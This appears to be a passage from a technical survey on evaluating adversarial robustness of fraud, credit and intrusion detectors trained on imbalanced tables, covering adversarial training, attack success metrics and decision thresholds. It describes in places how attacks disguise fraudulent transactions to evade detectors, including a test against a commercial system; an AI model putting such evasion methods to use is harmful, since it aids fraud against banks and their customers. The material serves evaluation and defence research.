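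### Adversarial training as a minimax problem

Adversarial training chooses the classifier's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of (1/*n*) Σᵢ *wᵢ* · max *L*(*f*_θ(*x′ᵢ*), *yᵢ*), where ‖*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*‖ ≤ ε

Here *L* is the loss and *wᵢ* is the row's weight, which is 1 without class weights. The inner maximisation finds the allowed change to each training row that most increases the current classifier's loss, usually with PGD. The outer minimisation then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered rows, and the two steps alternate until training ends.

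Without weights, the quantity to minimise is

π × (average worst-case loss of positives) + (1 − π) × (average worst-case loss of negatives)

For the bank, π is 0.005, so a given improvement on the average legitimate payment counts 199 times as much as the same improvement on the average fraud. The standard procedure also alters the legitimate payments to look fraudulent.

The attack can make the imbalance worse. Suppose the classifier gives each legitimate payment a fraud probability of 1% and each fraud 60%, and that frauds account for 20% of the total logarithmic loss. If the attack multiplies the odds of fraud by six for each legitimate payment and divides them by six for each fraud, the loss on each legitimate payment grows almost sixfold, but the loss on each fraud only triples. The frauds' share of the total loss falls to 12%. Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry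 Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, also warn that the inner maximisation may amplify the bias towards common classes.

### The first analysis, by Wang and colleagues

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) were the first to study this problem, in *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept 5,000 training images for each of five classes and 50 for each of the others. After ordinary training, accuracy on the common classes was about twice that on the rare ones. After adversarial training, accuracy on the common classes was 16 times that on the rare ones, and three of the five rare classes had zero accuracy even without an attack.

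They then trained classifiers on 5,000 cats and 50 horses and raised the weight on horses. With ordinary training, this reduced accuracy on cats only slightly. With adversarial training, a weight of 150 raised robust accuracy on horses from 0% to about 50% but cut it on cats from 100% to about 50%. The average over the two classes stayed at 50%, the same as for a classifier that always predicts "cat".

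Their explanation rests on how well the classifier can separate the classes. In their model, every column has an average of η in the common class and −η in the rare class, with variance σ² in both. Separability is *S* = η/σ², and the common class is *K* times as large. The best linear classifier adds up the columns and compares the sum with a boundary *b*:

*b* = ln(ρ/*K*) / (2*S*)

The published formula also multiplies *b* by the number of columns, which is correct only when there is one column, but the theorems below still hold after this is corrected. The weight ρ appears only in *b*, so in this model weighting moves the boundary without changing the ranking.

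Write *E*(*S*, ρ) for a class's error rate, and let *S*₁ be greater than *S*₂. Theorem 3.1 states that, for large enough *K*, the gap between the classes is wider when separability is poorer:

*E*_rare(*S*₁, 1) − *E*_common(*S*₁, 1) < *E*_rare(*S*₂, 1) − *E*_common(*S*₂, 1)

Theorem 3.2 concerns the cost of closing that gap. Setting ρ = *K* cancels the imbalance, and the common class then loses more when separability is poorer:

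*E*_common(*S*₁, *K*) − *E*_common(*S*₁, 1) < *E*_common(*S*₂, *K*) − *E*_common(*S*₂, 1)

With one column, a standard deviation of 1 and *K* = 99, the error rates are:

| | *S* = 1.5 | *S* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare class, no weights | 51% | 90% |
| Common class, no weights | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Either class, ρ = 99 | 7% | 16% |

The theorems are about ordinary classifiers on data that are easier or harder to separate. Wang and colleagues connect them to adversarial training with plots of the networks' internal features, which show the classes overlapping much more after adversarial training. The link is firmer for the one-column case, where Dobriban and colleagues' result shows that guarding both classes against a shift of 0.5 is equivalent to moving their averages from ±1.5 to ±1, which is the change from the left column to the right.

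Wang and colleagues' remedy, SRAT, adds a second loss that pulls the network's representations of same-class images closer together, and applies class weights only late in training. The table gives robust accuracy on the version of CIFAR-10 described above. The figures for common classes can be calculated from the other two columns because the test set has the same number of images in each class.

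| Adversarial training with | Rare classes | Common classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.6% | 59.2% | 30.4% |
| Class weights throughout | 10.3% | 40.8% | 25.6% |
| LDAM, late weights | 16.3% | 46.5% | 31.4% |
| LDAM, late weights and SRAT | 18.9% | 48.1% | 33.5% |

Class weights alone gained 9 points on the rare classes but lost 18 on the common ones. But when the common classes were only ten times as large as the rare ones, the same weights raised overall robust accuracy from 37.0% to 41.3%. Adding SRAT to LDAM, a loss that enforces a wider margin for rare classes, improved both groups, which suggests better separation, but by only 2 to 3 points. Most of the improvement on rare classes came from LDAM and the class weights applied late in training.

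All of this experimental evidence comes from images, either CIFAR-10 or photographs of house numbers. The attacker could change every pixel slightly and did not have to follow the constraints of tabular data, so the numerical results do not carry over to fraud detection.

### Later work on long-tailed data

"Long-tailed" data have a few large classes and many small ones. Classes can also do badly for reasons other than rarity. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that adversarial training widens the accuracy gaps between image classes even when every class has the same number of training images.

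*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) includes a test closer to tabular data, using logistic regression on two numeric columns. As the ratio between the classes rose from 1 to 5, accuracy on the rare class fell. Adversarial training also left the rare class with more errors under attack than ordinary training did, as in the two-Gaussian example at 1% prevalence.

*TAET* (2025) reports that robustness lags behind accuracy in long-tailed adversarial training and proposes averaging both over classes. Zhao and colleagues attack the classifier at intervals during training, record which classes it confuses and in which direction, and adjust the weights and margins accordingly. For a fraud detector, whose only errors are missed frauds and false alarms, much of this method would reduce to choosing a trade-off between the two.

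### Better ranking or more flags

In a one-column model, adversarial training cannot improve the ranking, because there is only one sensible way to order the rows. Once the weights cancel the imbalance, the ordinary and robust classifiers also have the same boundary. With several columns, adversarial training can make the classifier rely less on columns the attacker can change and more on the others.

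Suppose a dataset has two independent columns, each with an average of +1 for frauds and −1 for legitimate payments, and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The attacker can lower the first column by 2, which makes it useless for detection, but cannot change the second. The table compares two classifiers with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate.

| Classifier uses | Recall | Recall under attack |
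|---|---|---|
| Both columns | 69% | 18% |
| Second column only | 37% | 37% |

The second classifier ranks attacked frauds better but performs much worse on clean data. The first could also reach 37% recall under attack if the bank lowered its threshold, but its false-positive rate would rise to 4.1%. Readers could not tell these two improvements apart if a paper reported only recall under attack. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall under attack, and some networks in Simonetto and colleagues' benchmark give nearly every row the same label.

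### Evidence from attacked tables

Few studies of tables make this distinction. The clearest is *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Romano and colleagues, 2023), which used about 34 million online card payments from a payment network, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Melo and colleagues attacked only the frauds. They gave each kind of change a penalty based on interviews with fraud experts: 3 points for disguising the network connection, up to 26 for changing the amount and 49 for switching to another stolen card. After each change, they updated the columns derived from the payment, such as the total spent on the card in the past hour.

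The study measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false-positive rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold cannot improve this figure, so it reflects how well the classifier ranks attacked frauds above legitimate payments in the range where a bank operates. Without adversarial training, moderate attacks cut the figure by about 30%, and the strongest left the classifier no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this loss but lowered the figure by 4% to 7% on clean data. The main experiments altered only 5% of the training frauds in each round, because larger shares reduced performance on clean data further and gave similar robustness in the end.

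Adversarial training also raised PR-AUC under attack on three of Zeng and colleagues' four datasets. The exception was CCFD, which has the fewest frauds. Their neural network used class weights both with and without adversarial training, so the weights cannot explain the gain. But neither study varied class weights and adversarial training separately, so there is no tabular counterpart to Wang and colleagues' experiment with cats and horses.

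Alatawi retrained the intrusion detectors with a third label for adversarial flows, and the average attack success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.25. This is a 55% reduction; the paper reports 44%, which is about the share of the original rate that remains. Altered flows made up 47% of the malicious flows in the original attacked test, so with that mix the improvement should have raised balanced accuracy by about 7 points. It rose by only 3 points, from 0.79 to 0.82. The retrained detectors may have raised more false alarms or missed more unaltered intrusions, or the two averages may not be comparable because the original detectors used two labels and the retrained ones used three.

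Evidence on oversampling under adversarial attack is weaker. *A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) credits a combination of SMOTE and adversarial training with better detection of rare intrusions, but the combined result doesn't isolate SMOTE's contribution. *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (Basuki and Kurniasih, 2026) used a generative network to produce extra rows for three rare classes in CICIDS2017, a table of network flows. On clean data, F1 for web attacks rose from 0.29 to 0.61. Under adversarial attack, every classifier trained without the extra rows lost 100% of its performance, while those trained with them scored higher than on clean data.

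That last result is suspicious because a real attack should not make detection easier. The same kind of generator produced both the extra training rows and the attacks, so the classifiers had in effect been trained on examples similar to the attacks. The decision tree trained with the extra rows also had a false-trigger rate of up to 49% on benign traffic with added random noise. For infiltration, the rarest class, the generator had only 29 real rows to learn from and failed to reproduce them.

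## Which rows are attacked and what counts as success

Melo and colleagues altered only the fraudulent card payments, so their attack can worsen a detector's results only by making it miss more frauds. Raj and colleagues altered every network flow in their test set, including the benign ones, so their attack can also worsen results by causing more false alarms.

### The case for attacking only positives

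A fraudster controls the fraudulent payments and wants the bank to accept them. An honest customer has no reason to alter a payment, especially not to make the bank block it. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, builds on this difference by modelling an attacker who steals a customer's login details, makes transfers in the customer's name and wants the detector to classify them as legitimate.

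An evaluator who also alters legitimate payments measures mistakes that this attacker isn't trying to cause. At the bank, those payments outnumber frauds by 199 to 1, so they would dominate any average over both classes.

Fraudulent rows can also affect how a detector classifies genuine ones. Fraud detectors often use totals and averages over a customer's recent payments, and Carminati and colleagues' detectors do so for periods from an hour to a month. A fraud therefore changes those columns in the customer's next genuine payments, which may then look suspicious. An evaluation that alters fraudulent rows will miss these false alarms unless it also recalculates the later rows.

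### Attackers who want false alarms

Some attackers want false alarms. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, study attackers who trigger many alerts to exhaust the people reviewing them. In one example, an intruder repeatedly tries to log in to a database with the wrong password while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The login alerts keep the operators too busy to respond to the temperature sensors. In the paper's simulations, making some alerts less prominent reduced the risk from such attacks by up to 20%.

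False alarms can also do other kinds of harm. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) warns that they may trigger automatic responses, such as wiping important data. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack on text moderation that makes an attack detector raise alarms while the underlying classifier still works correctly, so that moderators waste time and stop trusting the detector. Carminati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may want legitimate payments classified as fraud, but they don't test this.

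Robust recall can stay the same when attackers flood a bank with false alerts. Suppose they send 2,000 small payments designed to look fraudulent, raising the number of alerts from 900 to 2,900. If the staff can check only 900 alerts and choose them at random, they will reach about 124 of the 400 flagged frauds. Robust recall is still 80%, because no fraud's score has changed.

Attackers who want to cause false alarms create as many new rows as they can afford, so altering honest customers' existing rows would not measure this threat well. Hiding fraud and causing false alarms therefore need separate results. The evaluator can report robust recall for hidden fraud. For false alarms, the useful figures are how many an attacker can cause at a given cost and how many real frauds the reviewers then miss.

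### A guarantee for one class

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is safe, because a better attack might succeed. A robustness certificate proves that no change smaller than some radius *r* can alter the classifier's decision on a given row. Certification methods usually try to protect every class. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) seek certificates for only one "sensitive" class, reasoning that spammers try to make spam look legitimate and never the reverse. They give financial fraud, malware and malicious network traffic as other examples of this asymmetry.

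Their method uses a convex score *g*, meaning that the function never falls below any of its tangents. If the attacker changes a row *x* by δ, then

*g*(*x* + δ) ≥ *g*(*x*) + ∇*g*(*x*) · δ ≥ *g*(*x*) − ‖∇*g*(*x*)‖\* ‖δ‖

Here ∇*g*(*x*) is the list of the score's slopes in each column. The size of that list, ‖∇*g*(*x*)‖\*, depends on how the budget measures distance. For a budget on the largest change in any column, it is the sum of the absolute slopes. A row flagged at threshold τ therefore stays flagged as long as

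‖δ‖ < *r*(*x*) = (*g*(*x*) − τ) / ‖∇*g*(*x*)‖\*

For a single column with *g*(*x*) = *x*², a threshold of 1 and a row at *x* = 3, the score is 9 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is (9 − 1)/6, or about 1.33. The attacker would have to move the row by 2, to *x* = 1, so the certified radius is valid but smaller than the true distance. The full theorem also covers classifiers that transform the columns first, and divides the radius by the most that this transformation can stretch distances.

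The same argument does not work for negative rows, because a convex function can rise much faster than its tangent. Pfrommer and colleagues leave those rows unprotected in exchange for a simple formula that is quick to calculate. On images made from malware files, a certificate took about 3 milliseconds, compared with nearly two minutes for methods that classify many randomly altered copies of each file.

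Robust recall at budget ε is guaranteed to be at least the share of positives that the classifier flags with a radius of at least ε. Lowering τ enlarges every radius, and a classifier that flags everything has infinite radii. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore compare methods at the threshold where both classes have the same clean accuracy. That threshold would be unworkable for the bank, because if recall there were 80%, the false-positive rate would be 20%, or 19,900 false alarms for 400 detected frauds.

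Their experiments used malware and images of digits, clothes, cats and dogs, but no fraud tables. On a table, the certificate would cover every row within the radius, including infeasible ones, so it would still hold if the data's rules excluded some of those rows. But changing a category may move a row well outside the radius, as with any numerical budget, and the certificate would not cover that change.

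### Robust recall from clean recall and attack success

Let *R* be clean recall, *A* the attack success rate among detected positives, and *B* the share of previously missed positives that the attacker's changes expose. Then

robust recall = *R*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*)*B*

Evaluators can usually set *B* to zero, because a fraudster whose payment already passes has no reason to alter it. This leaves

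robust recall = *R* × (1 − *A*)

For the bank, this is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5), or 40%. The simpler formula can fail if the attacker cannot see the detector's decisions and disguises every fraud using a substitute model, because some of those changes may raise a fraud's score. If the detector then caught 5% of the frauds it had originally missed, the bank's robust recall would be 41%.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports both clean and robust recall. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on synthetic tables. To classify a new row, it takes a set of labelled rows as additional input, so it needs no further training. Djilani and colleagues tested two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, against seven conventional classifiers, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They attacked only positive rows, first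 with gradient steps and then with a slower genetic search, both designed to keep the altered rows within the rules of the data. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean recall | Robust recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiDS | XGBoost | 80.4% | 35.7% | 56% |
| WiDS | TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 30.8% | 56% |
| WiDS | TabICL | 75.5% | 30.5% | 60% |
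| Lending Club | XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 85% |
| Lending Club | TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 85% |

On both datasets, the attack succeeds equally often against XGBoost and TabPFNv2, but XGBoost has higher robust recall because it detected more positives before the attack. On WiDS, XGBoost still identifies 357 of every 1,000 patients who died when under attack, compared with 308 for TabPFNv2. The difference can be much larger. If a detector catches 10% of frauds and an attack makes it miss a fifth of those, the attack's success rate is only 20%, but the detector's robust recall is 8%, far below the bank's 40%.

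XGBoost's advantage on WiDS may come from flagging more patients in both classes. Djilani and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four cells of the confusion matrix. Together with recall and prevalence, it implies a false-positive rate of about 19% for XGBoost and 12% for TabPFNv2.

### Success averaged over every row

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, compare five attacks on four classifiers and eleven tables. They calculate the attack success rate over all *n* test rows:

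attack success rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*f*(*x′ᵢ*) ≠ *yᵢ*]

The term in the sum is 1 if the classifier gets the altered row wrong and 0 otherwise. This makes the attack success rate the error rate under attack, or one minus robust accuracy. It includes both classes and counts rows the classifier had already misclassified. On Higgs, a table of physics data, logistic regression has a clean accuracy of 63.7%, so the attack success rate is 36.3% before the attack changes any rows. He and colleagues include a budget of zero as a baseline, which lets readers see where each curve starts, but the curves don't show how much of the later rise comes from each class.

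When positives are rare, this measure understates attacks on them, just as accuracy does. Disguising all 400 of the bank's detected frauds would leave accuracy at 99.0%, so the success rate would be only 1%. An attack that hid no frauds but made half of the legitimate payments look fraudulent would score about 50%. Leaving out rows that were already misclassified does not solve the problem, because disguising all 400 frauds would then count as success on only 400 of the 99,400 remaining rows, or 0.4%.

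One of the eleven tables, jm1, shows how this might affect a published result. About 19% of the software modules in jm1 have defects. The four classifiers' clean accuracies are between 80.7% and 81.1%, close to the accuracy of labelling every module defect-free. He et al. consider accuracy above 60% high enough for a meaningful test, so all four pass. They report that several attacks suddenly raise the success rate on jm1 from its baseline to nearly 100%. If the classifiers were labelling almost every module defect-free, the defective modules already counted as successes before any attack, and nearly all of the jump came from defect-free modules that the attacks caused the classifiers to label defective.

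### FraudBench's protocols and flip counts

Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench to test how much robustness results depend on the evaluation rules. They used four datasets (CCFD, IEEE-CIS, Lending Club and Sparkov) and three kinds of model: a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from those two and a logistic regression. For each of three random seeds, they sampled a tenth of each dataset and held out a fifth of that sample for testing.

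Their main attack on the neural network takes ten gradient steps, with a budget of 0.1 per column. They ran it under several protocols:

- Protocol A ignores the rules of the data.
- Protocol B runs the same attack and filters out infeasible rows afterwards.
- Protocol C1 repairs the row after each step. On Lending Club, it recalculates the instalment from the loan's amount, interest rate and term. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it restores a single valid category in each one-hot block.
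- Protocol C2 makes the same repairs and also freezes every column outside the attacker's control.

CCFD has only A and B, because its anonymised columns have no known rules to enforce. For the other datasets, the table gives the average number of "feasible flips", which are altered rows that obey the rules and get a different prediction from the original row.

| Protocol | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
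|---|---|---|---|
| A: unconstrained | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: filtered afterwards | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| C1: repaired during the attack | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| C2: repaired, with columns frozen | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

On Lending Club, the count rises from 3.7 to 2,832.3, a factor of about 765. The filtered result alone would make the model look almost immune to attack.

The unconstrained attack also changed thousands of predictions, but nearly all of the loans it produced broke a rule. The constrained attack is therefore not 765 times better at changing predictions. Zeng and colleagues report the share of flips that are feasible. Under C1 it is 73.2%, which implies about 2,829 flips in total, almost the same as under C2. Under A it is 0.1%, which, given rounding, could mean anywhere from about 2,500 to 7,400 flips.

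Freezing columns probably raised the feasible count because C1 repairs only the instalment and can leave other rules broken, such as the rule that a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. A borrower cannot edit those columns, so C2 freezes them and the rule holds. On IEEE-CIS, freezing columns lowered the feasible count. The total number of flips, feasible or not, fell from about 198 to 4, which suggests that the model relied mostly on columns the attacker could not change.

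We can't tell from these counts how many frauds or defaults escaped detection, because Zeng and colleagues count a flip whenever the prediction changes, in either direction and for either class. The Lending Club test set has about 26,800 loans, including roughly 5,400 defaults. The attack would have hidden more than half of those defaults if all 2,832 flips were defaults that the model had detected, but far fewer if most were repaid loans that the model now flagged.

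On Sparkov, some of the flipped predictions must be for legitimate payments. Zeng and colleagues also used Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs only the model's outputs. Without constraints, it flipped an average of 163 of the neural network's predictions, but the test set has only about 155 frauds (0.6% of about 25,900 payments). Even if the network had caught every fraud and the attack had hidden them all, about eight flips would have to be on legitimate payments. The real number is probably higher, since the network is unlikely to have caught every fraud.

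### What to do with infeasible rows

Suppose an attacker alters the 400 frauds that the bank had detected, while the legitimate payments stay unchanged. The classifier misses 300 of the altered rows, but 200 of those 300 are infeasible. It still flags the other 100 altered rows, all of which are feasible. The evaluator can treat the 200 infeasible rows in three ways.

| Treatment of the 200 infeasible rows | Frauds evaluated | Attack success rate | Robust recall | Prevalence |
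|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them as successes | 500 | 75% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Discard them | 300 | 50% | 33% | 0.3% |
| Count them as failed attacks | 500 | 25% | 60% | 0.5% |

Discarding the infeasible rows removes 200 frauds from the test set. The success rate is then a share of 200 detected frauds instead of 400, and robust recall is a share of 300 frauds instead of 500. Prevalence also falls, which changes precision and accuracy. Two classifiers would also have different test sets, because an attack produces different infeasible rows for each. Counting the rows as failed attacks keeps all 500 frauds in the test set and the prevalence at 0.5%. It also matches practice if the bank's checks reject impossible records.

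When an attack produces an infeasible row, Simonetto and colleagues put the original row back and count it as correctly classified. Zeng and colleagues write that protocol B discards infeasible rows, but their results suggest they put the originals back too. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the main attack produced essentially no feasible rows, so discarding the infeasible ones would have left almost nothing to score. Yet the area under the precision-recall curve for protocol B exactly equals the clean value on both datasets.

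Putting the original row back is fair only if the attack tried to obey the rules. Simonetto and colleagues' attack does try, so its failures are some evidence of robustness. Under protocol B, the attack ignores the rules, and on these two datasets the evaluator just tests the classifier on clean data again. Zeng and colleagues themselves warn against reading the filtered results as a measure of robustness.

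### Which label is the positive class

Even a positive-only result is ambiguous if the paper doesn't make clear which class is positive. Simonetto and colleagues code loans that borrowers failed to repay as 1, but their summary table lists the outcome to flip as "Reject loan request", although the lender had approved every loan in the data. For WiDS, the same table lists "Expected survival", while their description of the attack refers to patients who did not survive. The 8.6% prevalence is consistent with death being the positive class. It is unclear who would want to disguise a dying patient as a likely survivor, so we can learn little about real attackers from the choice of class on this dataset.

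Djilani and colleagues use the same two datasets. They describe an attacker who wants to change a row's label to 1, with loan approval as an example. But they measure the share of rows truly in class 1 that the classifier still labels 1 after the attack. An attacker who wants that label gains nothing by altering rows that already have it.

Their clean results on Lending Club show that class 1 is the loans that defaulted, so the attacks they measure hide defaults. The share of all rows that a classifier assigns to class 1 equals prevalence × recall / precision, and TabPFNv2 has a recall of 60.1% and a precision of 33.9%. If class 1 were the 80% of loans that borrowers repaid, the model would have to assign 142% of rows to it, which is impossible. If class 1 is the 20% that defaulted, the share is 35%.

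A reader who assumes that class 1 is the class to detect can miss an attack's effect. Niewzwaag and colleagues coded repaid loans as 1, and logistic regression's recall for that class was 84.3% both before and after FGSM, although the attack cut its recall for defaults by 10.4 points.

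## The decision threshold inside the attack

An attack on positive rows also needs a rule for when a row has escaped detection. The detector's threshold τ is such a rule, but many attacks use 0.5 instead. These attacks come from image recognition, where the predicted class is usually the one with the highest probability. With two classes, that is the class with a probability above 0.5.

Fraud detectors often use thresholds far below 0.5. The bank's costs put its threshold at 0.02, and when frauds are rare, few payments have a fraud probability above 0.5. Not all detectors use low thresholds, however. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that malware classifiers often have conservative thresholds, to avoid false alarms on the many harmless files. Class weights raise the scores, so 0.5 can be a low threshold for a weighted classifier.

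If a bank's detector scores a fraudulent payment at 0.90, an attack that stops once the score falls below 0.5 might lower it to 0.48 and record a success. The bank would still flag the payment if its own threshold is below 0.48. If the payment's score starts at 0.30, the attack makes no changes because the row already counts as a success.

### From 0% to 100% on German Credit

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem with three standard attacks in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*. Their main test used German Credit, a table of 1,000 loan applications. They treated the 300 rejected applications as fraudulent, assuming that an attacker would want them accepted.

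The XGBoost classifier's threshold was chosen on validation data from 140 applicants, 42 of them risky. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier detected 16 of the risky applicants (38.1% recall) with 66.6% precision. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, which gave the best F2 (a version of F1 that favours recall), raised detections to 40 (95.2% recall) and reduced precision to 42.6%. On the test data, the classifier detected 82 risky applicants (91% recall). The attacks were attempts to get those 82 accepted.

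All three attacks came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library. Boundary and HopSkipJump search for an accepted row as close as possible to the original, using only the classifier's decisions. ZOO uses the classifier's scores to estimate which changes would help. Cartella and colleagues ran each attack with the library's defaults and then added their modifications one at a time. The last three columns show how many changes were made, across all the altered applications, to ten fields that they assumed a loan officer would check.

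| Version of the attack | Success rate, all three attacks | Boundary | HopSkipJump | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library defaults, threshold 0.5 | 0% | – | – | – |
| Threshold 0.192 | 100% | – | – | – |
| Also valid data types | 100% | 592 | 554 | 159 |
| Also a penalty for changing checked fields | 100% | 214 | 465 | 133 |
| Also no changes to fixed fields | 100% | 228 | 418 | 153 |

Only the threshold differs between the first two rows, so the 0% results from a faulty evaluation and does not measure the classifier's robustness. On the validation data, only 16 of the 40 detected applicants had scores above 0.5. If the test data were similar, about 49 of the 82 applications were below 0.5 before the attack. The attacks look for the smallest change that counts as success, so they would have left the other 33 or so just under 0.5.

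The 100% success rate does not measure robustness either, because the attacks had no perturbation budget. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen et al., 2025) points out that the Boundary attack first finds an input that already passes and then moves it towards the original. Success is therefore almost guaranteed, and the useful result is how much the attacker had to change. In the final version, ZOO changed an average of 1.9 checked fields per application and HopSkipJump changed 5.1. A success rate for attackers who can change at most two fields, for example, would measure the classifier's robustness better.

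Cartella and colleagues also tried their method on a fraud detector in commercial use. They altered 44 fraudulent transactions using a substitute model and submitted them. The detector gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original and automatically accepted six.

### The original and corrected ZOO losses

The error is easiest to see in ZOO, because the threshold is part of its formula. The attack looks for the altered row *x′* that minimises

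‖*x′* − *x*‖² + *c* · *f*(*x′*)

The first term is the squared distance from the original row, *f* is a loss that measures how far the attack is from succeeding, and *c* sets the balance between them. Write *p* for the altered row's fraud probability. With two classes, the loss in *ZOO* (2017) becomes

*f* = max(log *p* − log(1 − *p*), −ν)

The constant ν is zero unless the attacker wants a safety margin. The loss then reaches its minimum of zero as soon as *p* is 0.5 or less. Cartella and colleagues replaced it with

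*f* = max(*p* − τ, −ν)

which reaches zero only when *p* is at or below the real threshold.

One application had an original score of 0.275. The classifier rejects it because the score is above the 0.192 threshold. But the original loss and the distance are both zero for the unchanged row, so the attack's best solution is to change nothing. The corrected loss starts at 0.083, so the attack continues. ZOO got the application accepted by changing only the status of the applicant's checking account, which lowered the score to 0.127.

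The correction also removes the logarithms. *ZOO* calls them essential, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all of the probability. A loss could keep them and still use the right threshold:

*f* = max(log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − log(τ/(1 − τ)), −ν)

At τ = 0.5 this is the original loss.

### Is imbalance to blame?

Cartella and colleagues conclude that the original attacks cannot be applied directly to an unbalanced problem. But the German Credit data is only mildly imbalanced, with 30% of applications positive, and their choice of F2 would have produced a low threshold even with equal classes.

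The general F-score is

*F*_β = (1 + β²) · *TP* / (β² · *P* + *n*)

where *TP* is the number of true positives, *P* the number of positive rows and *n* the number of flagged rows. Flagging one more row with fraud probability *p* adds (1 + β²)*p* to the top on average and 1 to the bottom. This raises the score only if (1 + β²)*p* is greater than the current *F*_β. With accurate probabilities, the best threshold is therefore the highest achievable *F*_β divided by 1 + β².

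An F-score cannot exceed 1, so the best threshold for F1 is at most 0.5. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) also gives this limit. For F2, the limit is 0.2 at any prevalence, and the threshold of 0.192 is just below it.

The attacks failed because they and the classifier used different thresholds. A fraud detector with a threshold of 0.5 would not have this problem even at a prevalence of 0.5%, while a classifier with balanced classes and a threshold of 0.2 would. Imbalance makes the mismatch more likely because classifiers often use low thresholds when positives are rare. Cartella and colleagues say they got similar results on IEEE-CIS, which is much less balanced, but they give no figures.

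### Attacks that minimise the score

An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can push the score as low as the budget allows. Biggio, Corona and colleagues recommend this in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017) because a defender can stop attacks that barely cross the boundary with a slight change to the threshold. It also makes success more likely when the attacker has only a substitute model to work with. Cartella and colleagues planned to aim for a lower threshold in future work for the same reason.

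*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* includes the decision threshold in its definition of an attack. Its genetic search, MoEvA2, minimises the classifier's score, the size of the change and any violation of the data's rules. A result counts as successful only if the score is below the threshold, the change is within budget and the row satisfies every rule.

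When an attack minimises the score, evaluators can save the lowest feasible score it finds for each positive row and use these to calculate robust recall at any threshold without running the attack again. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change have to be rerun for each threshold.

Some definitions of attack success put the decision boundary at zero. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), an attack succeeds when the score changes sign. This definition works for any detector if the evaluator first subtracts the decision threshold τ from the score.

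### Four ways to set the threshold

The choice of threshold changes the measured robustness even when the attack uses the threshold correctly. The table uses the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the same attack and a prevalence of 1%. The second column gives each boundary as a fraud probability. The lowest-cost rule uses the bank's costs.

| Rule | Threshold | Recall | Recall under attack | Attack success rate | False-positive rate |
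|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 49% | 30% | 39% | 0.1% |
| Best F1 | 0.32 | 59% | 39% | 33% | 0.3% |
| Best F2 | 0.13 | 73% | 54% | 26% | 0.8% |
| 1% false-positive rate | 0.11 | 75% | 57% | 24% | 1.0% |
| Lowest cost | 0.02 | 90% | 78% | 13% | 4.1% |

The classifier and the attack are the same in every row, but the success rate ranges from 13% to 39%. Part of the improvement in recall comes with more false alarms (last column).

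The default weighs both kinds of error equally, so it rarely suits fraud detection, and tuning for the best F-score can be a large improvement. In a simulated example with about 2% positives, *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) raised the best F1 from 58.0% to 67.5% by tuning the threshold. But the F-score has no direct connection to costs, and its best threshold depends on prevalence. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by writing F1 in terms of recall *R*, the false-positive rate *q* and prevalence:

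F1 = 2π*R* / (π(1 + *R*) + (1 − π)*q*)

An analyst who tunes F1 on a balanced sample will therefore get the wrong threshold for a table with few frauds.

A fixed false-positive rate avoids this, and there are plenty of negative rows to estimate it from. It also suits a bank with limited staff to check alerts. Melo and colleagues used a rate of 1% for this reason, and at that rate their card-fraud detector caught 58% of frauds before any attack. The lowest-cost rule is best when the bank knows its costs, but it needs either accurate probabilities or a search for the lowest-cost threshold on validation data with a realistic prevalence.

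### Freezing the threshold

Whichever rule the evaluator uses, they should choose the threshold on clean validation data and keep it fixed during the attack. Choosing it on the test data would inflate the clean results, and choosing it again after the attack would hide some of the damage. In the example above, retuning for the best F1 on attacked data raises recall under attack from 39% to 45% and the false-positive rate from 0.28% to 0.43%. The bank couldn't do this during a new attack, because it would have to know which of the payments it had let through were fraudulent.

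Some teams review a fixed share of cases, a rule that *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) calls rate-fixed. When disguised frauds drop down the ranking, payments with lower scores take their places in the review queue, so the score threshold falls. For these teams, the evaluator should hold the share fixed and let the score threshold change.

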